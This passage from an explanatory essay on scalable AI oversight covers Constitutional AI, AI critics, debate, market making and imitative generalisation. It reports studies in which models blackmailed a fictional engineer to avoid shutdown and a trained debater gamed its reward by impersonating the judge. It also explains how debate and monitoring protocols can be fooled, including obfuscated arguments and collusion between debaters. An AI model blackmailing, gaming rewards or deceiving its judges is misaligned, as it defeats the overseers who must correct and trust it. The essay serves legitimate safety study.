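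Tools can also take an agent into situations that its safety training didn't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) revisit a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. They now think the main cause was that nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations without tools, which had been enough for chatbots but not for agents that could send emails. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the training conversations made the models behave better in the test, even though the tools were useless for the requests in those conversations.

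An agent can pass every test in conversation and still misbehave once it has an email account. This can happen without any change in its values, because the earlier tests gave it no chance to act on them.

### Criticism against a written principle

A written principle can also serve as c. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a short list of principles. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) started with a model trained only to be helpful, which readily helped with harmful requests.

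For instance, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask it to identify anything harmful or illegal in its reply. It answers that breaking into someone's network invades their privacy and may be against the law. Next they ask it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and the new reply advises the user not to break in. In the notation above, x is the user's request, and c consists of the first reply, the principle and the criticism. For distillation, the researchers keep only the request and the rewritten reply, and train a model to produce that reply directly from the request.

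Bai and colleagues did this for 182,831 requests, rewriting each reply four times with a principle chosen at random from 16 each time. The first rewrite removed most of the harm. Later rewrites kept raising the harmlessness score but made the replies less helpful, and the researchers trusted high scores less. Using more principles made the replies more varied but no less harmful.

In a second stage, a model compared pairs of replies according to a principle. Its choices were used to train a preference model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. People labelled which replies were more helpful but not which were more harmful. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmfulness. That comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer replies that explained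 their objections, whereas the older human labels had rewarded evasive replies.

The gain comes mostly from knowledge already in the model. The model could identify breaking into a network as wrong, and it applied that knowledge when given the principle. This limits the method, since a model that doesn't identify a harm won't remove it when told to remove all harms.

The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten replies were usually better than the originals. Large models did almost as well when they skipped the criticism and rewrote the reply directly. Training them therefore depends little on the criticism, but reading the criticism may not show why a reply changed. With too much reinforcement learning, the model became overly harsh or added stock reassurance, telling users that they were valued and cared for, presumably because the preference model rewarded such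 phrases too often.

### How Anthropic uses its constitution now

Anthropic has trained its Claude models with versions of this method since 2023. In January 2026 it published *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long document that replaces the earlier list of principles and gives reasons for its guidance. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to produce material for training future versions of Claude. This material includes explanations of the constitution, conversations in which it might matter, replies that fit its values, and rankings of possible replies.

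Kutasov and colleagues describe experiments behind the change. They tested whether a model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime when it had the chance. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then had the model write the examples under an extra instruction, such as one to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, and removed the instruction before training. Training on these examples reduced the rate to about 3%.

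That is context distillation with a moral instruction as c. The earlier examples already showed good behaviour, but the new ones more often gave the reasons for it.

The researchers got a similar improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user, rather than the model, faces an ethical dilemma. Claude drafts its advice, then rereads the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites the advice to fit. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of 1%. The researchers trust these conversations more than examples modelled on the tests, because a model trained on such examples may behave well only on the tests.

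Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, which reduced blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the researchers don't claim that any of this would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they haven't tested.

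### Helping the person who checks

In IDA, the human overseer needs amplifying as much as the agent does, because the overseer's judgments train the next agent. An AI critic, a model that finds mistakes in another model's work, can help. For example, if the critic flags that line 212 of a long program divides by zero when a list is empty, the overseer can check that in a minute, without having to read through much of the program.

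The benefit depends on how the reviewer uses the saved time. Suppose that 20 of 100 programs contain a serious bug, and that the reviewer alone would find 10 of the bugs and the critic alone would find 12. If the two tend to miss different bugs and the reviewer still reads everything, they find about 16 together. If the reviewer checks only the code the critic flags, they find 12. If the critic then catches only 6 because a new kind of bug appears, a reviewer who relies on it this way finds fewer bugs than they would have found without help.

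In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect with two other kinds of help. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was lying or whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Three people answered each question without help, and another three answered it with each kind of help. The most common answer in each group was taken as the group's answer.

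Without help, the groups were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions, the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time. The researchers had chosen tasks that are difficult for models, so people would probably have less to add on easier ones.

In the first kind of help, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with short reasons, in random order and with none marked as preferred. In the second, Google's Gemini split the question into parts, filled in the answers it had high confidence in and left the rest to the person, who could change anything.

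| | Sonnet's suggested answers | Gemini's partly completed work |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People's accuracy with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| On questions the model got wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| On questions the model got wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change on questions the model got right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hides how much worse people did on the questions Sonnet got wrong. Sonnet got 347 of every 1,000 questions wrong. People got 127 of these right without help, but only about 71 with Sonnet's suggestions. They made up for most of this loss on questions that Sonnet had answered correctly, where an overseer wasn't needed. On detailed unsafe plans, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

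Showing alternatives didn't prevent this. In one set of questions about deception, Sonnet sometimes preferred a wrong answer but also suggested the right one. In those cases, people who picked one of its suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time. In a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its work instead of contributing their own knowledge.

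Shi and colleagues treat these as observational comparisons, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the change. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias, but Sonnet's suggestions lowered it by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions. The models could search the web when they answered those factual questions on their own, but not when they helped people.

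The researchers also tried leaving people's answers unchanged and choosing afterwards between the person's answer and the model's. They usually did this by comparing how confident each was, which is unreliable when the model is confident but wrong. Across 260 combinations of settings, even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse on average than always trusting whichever of the two was more accurate overall.

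For IDA, a small rise in H's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of better oversight. If the next agent learns from judgments that repeat the current agent's mistakes, training reinforces those mistakes. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgment before showing them any advice, or giving them evidence without the model's verdict, which worked better in an earlier study. Critics could also argue against each other, so that the overseer hears more than one side.

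Expert judgment is also scarce, and context distillation can teach it to a cheaper model. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a cheaper grading model reads an expert grader's comments on an answer and writes its own assessment. The researchers discard assessments that mention the comments and train the grader on the rest. This recovered about 80% of the performance gap, although the researchers had to stop training early when it became unstable. Comments alone worked as well as comments with scores, so an expert may only have to explain what is wrong with an answer.

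### When there is nothing left to absorb

The returns policy eventually stops helping, just as the solubility table did. Once the shop's model knows the policy perfectly, A(c, x) = A(x) for every question the policy covers. If distillation is imperfect, a second round can recover some of what the first missed, and a model that has improved in other ways may understand a difficult document better than before. But neither kind of gain can continue indefinitely with the same c.

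Further growth therefore needs new material, and the loop can go no faster than that material is produced. A model can absorb in an afternoon what the shop's managers write in a year. An agent can go beyond what people know only if c contains things that people don't know. These can come from experiments, from measurements, or from hypotheses that a system learns from data, if people can judge those hypotheses. An agent can also write its own lessons, but unless it has tried something out in the world, this is mostly a way of thinking longer.

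An agent given unlimited facts may still have limited abilities. A thousand more returns policies would make the shop's model an expert on returns but no better at designing a kettle. New methods, such as a better way to run experiments, could help with many tasks, but good methods are harder to find than facts.

Repetition also causes a practical problem. Ye and colleagues got 18.8% accuracy on a box-pushing puzzle when the teacher changed along with the student, compared with 53.9% when the teacher stayed fixed. IDA would avoid the worst of this if each agent finished training before it became the next teacher.

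### The source and the reader

This kind of amplification is only as safe as the source of c, which may contain a misprint or instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. While c is still a document, anyone can open and correct it, and the damage may end with the conversation. After distillation, the error carries into every later conversation, and there is no longer a document in which to correct it.

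Material that the agent writes itself needs checking too. One lesson in the Frozen Lake experiment wrongly describes the game's dangerous holes as walls. The advice is still to avoid them, so the mistake does little harm there, but it could mislead an agent in a game where walls are safe to touch. Anthropic asked earlier versions of Claude to comment on the new constitution, and people can still judge such comments for themselves. In a late round of IDA, though, they might depend on the agent to explain what its proposed changes would do.

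Giving the agent c is safe only if the source is trustworthy and the agent uses c with good intentions. In the blackmail test, the model reads company emails revealing that it is about to be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair. Some models treated the affair as leverage. After training on the advice conversations, a model considered blackmail, rejected it as a betrayal of basic ethical principles and accepted the shutdown. The emails were accurate in both cases, but they made the badly aligned models more dangerous.

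A constitution's effect depends in the same way on the model that reads it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so the training did more than teach them to recite it. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and the answers still differed in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn a lot about its intended character without fully adopting it.

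## Setting copies against each other before a judge

A critic's objection can be as hard to check as the work it criticises, so an overseer may also need someone to criticise the critic. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns this into a game. Two copies of an agent each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each copy gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

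The game amplifies the judge, who may be able to use the debaters' help to settle a question that the judge could neither answer nor check alone. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent on the judge's verdicts. After training, users can take the agent's opening answer and skip the debate, much as they would use a distilled agent without its helpers.

### A thousand receipts

Suppose the judge wants to know what 1,024 receipts add up to but has time to read only one. One debater, Alice, says £51,300. The other, Bob, says £51,200, which is correct. Alice must give a total for each half of the pile. Her two totals have to add to £51,300, so at least one is wrong, and Bob, who has added up the receipts himself, points to a half with a wrong total. Alice splits that half again, and Bob again points to a half with a wrong total. After ten splits, one receipt remains. Alice says it is for £130,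 but the judge reads it and sees that it is for £30.

The judge has checked ten small sums and read one receipt. If Alice had given the true total, all her later figures could have been true, and Bob would have had nothing to attack. Training should therefore teach both copies to tell the truth from the start. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

Debates about less clear-cut questions also follow a single line of argument. In another of the paper's examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They don't compare every detail of the two places. If Alice switches to Hawaii during the debate, she loses, because she has in effect admitted that Alaska wasn't the best answer.

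All this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They said only experiments could show whether it holds for a given kind of question and judge.

### What debate could reach in theory

To estimate the most that debate could achieve, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, q. In the table, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

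| Procedure | The answer is yes if | Problems covered |
|---|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | H(q) | P |
| One agent offers x, and the judge checks it | ∃x. H(q, x) | NP |
| A second agent replies with y | ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| The agents alternate for polynomially many turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

In the third row, Alice wins if she can make a statement that no reply from Bob can defeat. PSPACE, in the last row, contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves is an example. By a textbook theorem, every problem in PSPACE can be written in the form of the last row for some choice of H. A judge who can only run H will therefore reach the right answer to any of these problems if both debaters play perfectly.

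The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. It also doesn't show that training will find perfect play. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

They also found that the method can fail on questions about chance. Suppose Alice forecasts a company's sales by simulating 1,000 days, each with some random variation. She can choose slightly lucky variation every day, so that each day looks plausible to the judge but the final figure is extremely unlikely.

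### How debate relates to IDA

Christiano has written that debate doesn't appear to be an instance of iterated amplification, because it lacks separate amplification and distillation parts. Even so, he and Irving think the two approaches are nearly equivalent, in that probably both will work or neither will.

Debate and task decomposition both need arguments that break into pieces a person can check. Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people while at OpenAI, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that debate is another way to use the tree of questions and subquestions in HCH. IDA trains an agent to imitate the whole tree, while two debaters who already know the tree follow one path down it. Similarly, in complexity theory, PSPACE can be defined either by games of polynomial length, as in debate, or by recursion of polynomial depth, as in task decomposition.

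Debate needs much shallower trees than decomposition. If the judge can compare any two holidays, a debate with two statements is enough to find the best of a million, because Bob can beat any other choice by naming the best one. A decomposition that keeps halving the list needs about 20 levels. It also needs a person, or a model that imitates one, to think of useful subquestions, whereas in debate the opponent looks for the weak point. Irving and colleagues noted that this advantage disappears if developers make decomposition adversarial too, by training the model that asks the subquestions to catch errors in the answers.

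Debate is therefore much like decomposition in where its gains come from and how large they can be. It differs more in what is supposed to keep it safe. Decomposition starts with copies that people trust and tries to combine them without losing that trust. Debate doesn't require either copy to be trustworthy, because it relies on their opposed interests and on a judge who tends to favor the truth when two equally able debaters disagree. If it works, it could make an agent honest even if it wasn't before.

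This protection disappears if the copies stop opposing each other, which could happen if they find a flaw in the scoring software that lets both win. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for acting honestly, but nobody has a definition of honesty to put into the reward, and the two could agree on a consistent lie. The game also trains agents to be convincing, so if a judge reliably falls for some trick, the agents have a reason to learn it.

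### Predicting where the judge will end up

*AI safety via market making* (Evan Hubinger, 2020) proposes a variant in which the two models have different jobs. One model, M, predicts what the judge will believe at the end of the discussion. The other, Adv, offers arguments meant to move the judge as far as possible from M's prediction. Training repeats these two steps until M's predictions stop changing.

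Suppose the question is whether an expense claim is honest, and M predicts a 70% chance that the judge will eventually decide it is. Adv points out that two receipts have the same number, and M lowers the figure to 20%. Adv then points out that the receipts come from different shops, and M raises it to 75%. When no further argument makes a difference, M learns to predict the final opinion from the start. The developers keep M and discard Adv. M's answers should now match what the judge would believe after hearing every argument that could change their mind.

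The name comes from prediction markets. If a share costs 60 cents and pays $1 for a "yes", a trader who can raise the chance of "yes" to 90% makes 30 cents per share on average. The price can settle only when no trader knows of anything else that would move it.

Hubinger expected the result to be very similar to debate's, except that it would take account of every potentially convincing argument instead of only the best ones for two positions. But Adv must be myopic, optimizing only its reward for the current step. If Adv planned ahead, it could release its evidence bit by bit and collect a reward for every swing in M's prediction. Hubinger thought developers could enforce this per-step myopia more easily than the myopia debate needs, where an agent may plan within a debate but not across several.

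A commenter doubted that market making would be competitive. At best, M predicts what a person would think after reading t arguments, without trusting whoever made them. In debate, a transcript of length t can stand for an exponentially larger tree of arguments, because the judge can assume that the opponent would have attacked any weak branch. Market making changes how the agents play and what the developers keep, but it shares debate's main weakness, which is that the judge still has to tell good arguments from bad ones. If a false argument permanently persuades the judge, M will correctly predict a false belief. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) has since taken up the idea for groups of language models, as a possible alternative to debate.

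### When nobody can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported on debates about physics problems in which people played the debaters and the judges knew much less physics than they did. At first, dishonest debaters could win by being evasive or ambiguous, so the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One new rule lets a debater question a saved copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know what has been argued since. An opponent who keeps changing what a statement meant will then contradict the copy. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, this rule also lets debate solve problems beyond PSPACE in theory.

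No change to the rules stopped one dishonest tactic. Suppose Alice claims that all 1,024 receipts are genuine. Both debaters know from the bank statement that one is forged, but neither can tell which. Alice splits the pile in half and says both halves are genuine, and Bob can only guess which half to attack. They repeat this until one receipt is left. After ten guesses, Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the forgery. Otherwise, the judge sees a genuine receipt and Alice wins. Bob can offer the bank statement as a counterargument, but Alice can reply that it must contain a mistake she can't locate, just as Bob said about her receipts.

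Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing where the flaw is, by repeatedly choosing subclaims that sound relevant and would be true about half the time even if the main answer were wrong. The researchers could do this for every physics question they studied. These arguments looked much like honest ones, which can also be long and depend on every step being right. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step, which the researchers thought was probably too much to expect of a judge.

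This greatly reduces what debate can establish. If the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could have verified with that power. Barnes and Christiano believed the problem might limit IDA as well as debate. A tree of helpers can also produce a long argument with one fatal error that none of them can find.

### Two replies

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras gave the first reply in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their protocol, an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, and the judge needs even less. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. For a large change to a company's software, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains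 that such a document can be impossibly long even when the agent's own reasoning was short. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for similarly efficient protocols with only one agent.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returned to short debates but changed Bob's task. He now gives a probability for each of Alice's subclaims instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.

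In the forged receipt example, Bob says the pile certainly contains a forgery. He gives each half a 50% chance of containing it, each quarter 25%, and so on down to about 0.1% for a single receipt. Alice picks a receipt and says 0.1% is too high. The judge finds that the receipt is genuine, so Alice is right, but her reward is proportional to Bob's error and is only 0.1% of the stake. In earlier rounds, she earns something only if Bob's probability for a claim is inconsistent with his probabilities for its parts. She would also earn a reward at the start if her answer agreed with Bob's first estimate, but here it doesn't.

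Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that in this game, for any strategy a dishonest Alice uses, some Bob with moderately more computing power can hold her average reward close to what she gets by being right. They also proved that an honest Alice can always win if she can answer every subquestion and her argument is stable.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ · ε chance of being wrong. Suppose Alice claims that most studies of a drug found that it works, and two-thirds of them did. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. The claim that all 1,024 receipts are genuine is far more fragile. It can be certainly false even when each receipt has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being forged, so ρ is 1,024 if Alice splits the claim directly into receipts.

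When the only arguments Alice can find are unstable, the protocol rejects them even if they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss because it makes the system less useful but not less safe. They also think people should distrust conclusions that depend very precisely on many vague judgments. But even stable arguments need more computing power as they get deeper. The guaranteed reward for honesty is 1/ρ^(d+1) for an argument with d levels. With ρ = 4, this is 1/256 of the final stake at three levels and about one four-millionth at ten. Bob's errors have to stay smaller than the reward, and the computing power he needs grows with the inverse square of the error allowed.

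The main theorem of an earlier version contained an error in the definition of stability, which three new co-authors found and corrected. The proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists, not that training will find him. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), which studies a related game, shows that the training objective can matter. If a critic maximises only its worst-case result, every strategy is equally good, because in the worst case its opponent is always right and the critic always loses. Minimising regret, the gap between the critic's result and the best it could have achieved in the same situation, worked much better in one of the paper's examples.

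### Debates before human and model judges

Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels, and it recognised 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won for 88.9% of the images. The dishonest player had to name a false digit in advance. Without this rule, the honest player won for 74.4% of the images.

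Later experiments used language, with mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, when debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, debate did better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found in a similar set-up that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters helped more. But when another team removed the hidden text that year, judges who heard a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered directly. Much of the earlier gain may therefore have come from debaters passing on information, which a single honest adviser could also do.

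In 2025, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reported that debate beat consultancy on disputed factual claims. After a debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o with no special instructions was right 69.8% of the time. Models told to judge as particular kinds of people did better, reaching 78.5% when the debaters also knew whom they were addressing.

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct a judge who starts out wrong. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known technologies. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges answered before and after the debate. Of the 507 people who took part, about half began with a false belief about the general topic. The table shows how often the judges were right. The models in the table had no beliefs planted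 in their instructions.

| Judge | Before | After | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, after a debate on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| People, after consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Groups of people, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
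| Gemma 3 (4B), after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Chance alone could explain half of the gain in the first row, since people who ignored the debate and tossed a coin for their second answer would have gone from 41.3% to about 50%. The final score of 57.6% is also much too low for training an agent on one person's verdict. Keeping only the verdicts that people were at least 85% confident about raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but left just over a quarter of the verdicts.

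The model judges are a bigger problem for IDA, since people can't judge millions of debates. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse after consultancy, so it may be too easy to persuade. When the researchers told it to hold a false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, given similar instructions, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%.

Adding more copies of the same judge also doesn't help much. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that discussed the debate afterwards, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. People did better by voting separately, and discussing the debate added nothing.

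### Training by debate

These experiments used debaters that had not been trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both roles. As Alice, it solved competition-style maths problems, and as Bob, it wrote a short criticism of each solution. A smaller model, kept fixed during training, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in favour of the answer, and Bob's was the share against. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

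When Kenton and colleagues trained Alice without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and less than a third of the way through training she did so in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, these tricks didn't become the norm, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without him, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues care more about the stability than about the extra two points, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

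This is the best evidence so far that debate can protect a weak judge during training. But debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of Bob's criticism. Before that, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will usually teach agents to exploit the judge unless developers impose restrictions like this one. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly misled the judge with false objections.

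When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it voted, Bob behaved worse, inventing quotations and falsely accusing Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply brought accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge, although she too began to write in capital letters and make accusations.

Kenton and colleagues also tested the claim that truth has an advantage. They used the correct answers to train Bob to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and he learned this well. When they then rewarded him for persuading the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. Knowing the truth is apparently not enough to persuade such a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that in debates without training, a critic helped only if it was better than the judge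 at recognising correct answers.

All of these are maths problems with a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to have more trouble telling persuasion from sound reasoning when a question has no definite answer, such as which of two transit systems to choose.

### Knowledge without an argument

Even a perfect judge could use only what the debaters can put into an argument. So debate, like decomposition, struggles with skills that don't break into small steps, such as a fluent translator's.

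Barnes told Filan that debate is at best very inefficient at drawing out this kind of knowledge. An agent might say that a rule of thumb worked on all its training data, but the debaters would have to go back through the data to check this each time the rule came up. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people would need some other reason to trust what a model has learned from examples, or would have to restrict debate to arguments whose flaws debaters can reliably find.

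## Learning hypotheses that a human can judge

People would have a reason to trust what a model has learned from examples if a written account of it seemed plausible and fitted all the examples. Suppose a network learns from ten million patient records to predict who will need intensive care the next day. It may rely on a faint pattern in blood tests that no doctor has noticed. Even HCH couldn't find this pattern by reasoning from what people already know, because the evidence for it exists only in the records. The helpers in the tree could read all ten million records, but they would have to reread them for every question that depended on them.

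In 2020 Christiano considered this one of the largest remaining conceptual obstacles to both amplification and debate. If an AI learns such patterns and its overseers don't, it can suggest a plan that looks good to them but has consequences that only the AI can predict. Asking the AI about the plan may not help, because developers can train it only on questions whose answers people can check. It may therefore learn to give the answer a person would give, even when it could give a more accurate one.

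He replied with *Learning the prior* (2020), which proposes searching for background notes that people can read, judge and use. Beth Barnes explained the idea more simply in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021). She calls it "imitative generalisation" because people generalise, applying lessons from old cases to new ones, and the network imitates them.

### Notes that replace ten million records

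Let D be a set of old cases, each with a description xᵢ and a known outcome yᵢ, and let D* be the new cases. Normally a developer fits a network to D and applies it to D*. But many networks fit D equally well, and the details of training determine which one the developer gets. It might be the one with the smallest weights, or the one that gradient descent finds most easily. Training therefore has an implicit prior, a preference among explanations that doesn't come from the data. Christiano called this prior "somewhat strange" and thought it far from what a person would believe after studying D.

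If D is short, people can read it and make forecasts for a random sample of D*. A network trained on those forecasts then predicts what people would forecast for the rest of D*. Because the sample is random, the network doesn't have to handle a new kind of case.

When D is too long to read, the developer searches for a few pages of notes, z, that could replace reading it. The best notes, z*, are those that maximise

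log Prior(z) + Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

Prior(z) is the probability people give the notes before seeing any data. P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability a person who accepts the notes would give the outcome yᵢ after reading the description xᵢ. The sum runs over every case in D, but nobody has to think about more than one case at a time. People then use z* to make forecasts for a sample of D*, and a network learns from these forecasts.

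For the hospital, the notes might describe several ways to forecast a patient's condition and give estimates for the quantities involved. They can also include uncertainty, such as an estimate that each infected person infects between two and three others.

People can't make all these judgments, because testing a million versions of the notes on ten million records would take ten trillion of them. The developer therefore trains networks to predict what people would say about the notes and about each case. The developer also keeps collecting human judgments on the current version, so that the predictions stay accurate as the search changes the notes.

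### Huskies on grass

Barnes gives an example in which people label photos of dogs but don't know the breeds. Every husky in D is standing on snow, but some in D* are on grass. A network trained directly on D may learn that a white lower half means "husky", because that rule fits the photos in D as well as a description of the dog does. It will then mislabel huskies on grass.

A person would find the rule about white pixels absurd, even without knowing what a husky looks like. The table uses invented figures for 100 photos to show how this affects the score.

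| Notes: a husky is … | Prior | Probability people give the right label for each photo | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dog | 1 in 10 | 50% | −71.6 |
| any dog in a photo with a white lower half | 1 in 10 million | 90% | −26.7 |
| a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | −17.4 |

The first description is easy to believe but doesn't help with the photos. The other two are equally useful, so the choice between them depends on the prior, which favors the third. People then refer to the third description while labeling a sample of the new photos, and the final network learns from their labels that huskies can stand on grass.

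The data can outweigh the prior, though. If the rule about white pixels let people give the right label a probability of 99%, its score would be −17.1, and it would narrowly win. A longer set of notes could beat both, if the search found it. It might state that huskies look like wolves and that whoever took the old photos happened to photograph all the huskies in winter. With a prior of 1 in 10,000 and the same 99%, it would score −10.2, and people would know to ignore the part about winter when they labelled the new photos.

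Christiano expected that imitative generalisation would also leave the final network vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to fool it, because the network is still an ordinary one trained on human labels.

### What the data adds

Imitative generalisation improves the agent by learning from D, rather than by adding more thinking as decomposition does. The computer goes through the data, and people judge what is plausible. The amplified agent is a person with access to z*. This is much like the shop's model with the returns policy in view, except that nobody had to know or write z* beforehand.

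In this method, people make the predictions themselves from the notes z, so notes that sound good but are unrelated to the outcomes get a low score. A simpler method would train a network to make predictions and explain them, and penalise explanations that sound suspicious, but nothing would ensure that the explanations matched the network's reasons for its predictions.

A tree of helpers could in principle use D directly, but some debates or decompositions would then need a branch as large as the whole dataset, possibly at many points. Searching for z does this work once, and the result can be used for every later question. Christiano added that helpers with access to D would still have to decide what to do with it, and that their method would have to be at least as useful as ordinary machine learning.

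How far the step can go depends on what D contains. A second search through the same records may find more if the overseer has become stronger, because the overseer can then use notes it couldn't follow before. But no search can find the effect of a drug that none of the patients in the records took.

### When the notes are too long

A person who has read a few pages about dogs is worse at recognising them than someone who has spent years looking at them. Christiano thought this was a central problem, because the method has to match a network trained directly on D, and the notes might have to fill a library to do that.

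He therefore brought back amplification and debate. Two models could debate what to predict about a case, assuming everything in the library were true. Each would cite a few passages, and the judge would never read most of the library. Amplified humans would assess the prior in a similar way. Imitative generalisation therefore adds knowledge to decomposition or debate without replacing either, and it inherits their weaknesses, such as obfuscated arguments.

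The notes might need to be longer than a library, so Christiano suggested that a second model could represent them by producing any part on request. He doubted that a long flat text would work and preferred something like a tree, in which each complex idea leads to slightly simpler ones until they are simple enough for a person to read. In a later comment, he was less optimistic about this kind of compression. A trained network's weights already summarise D, so he now expected z to be about the same size as the weights. To be competitive, z might also have to look a lot like them. He wrote that this was "maybe in some sense just a reframing of the original problem".

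Barnes considered a version in which z is a neural network with written labels on its parts. For example, neuron 327 might be labeled as a detector of dogs' ears and the last neuron as a detector of huskies. People could then use the network to classify a photo without putting everything it does into words. But someone could also label the snow detector as a husky detector and do equally well on the old photos. The prior is supposed to prevent this, because a person who sees the "husky" neuron respond without any sign of ears, a tail or a fluffy coat should judge the label implausible.

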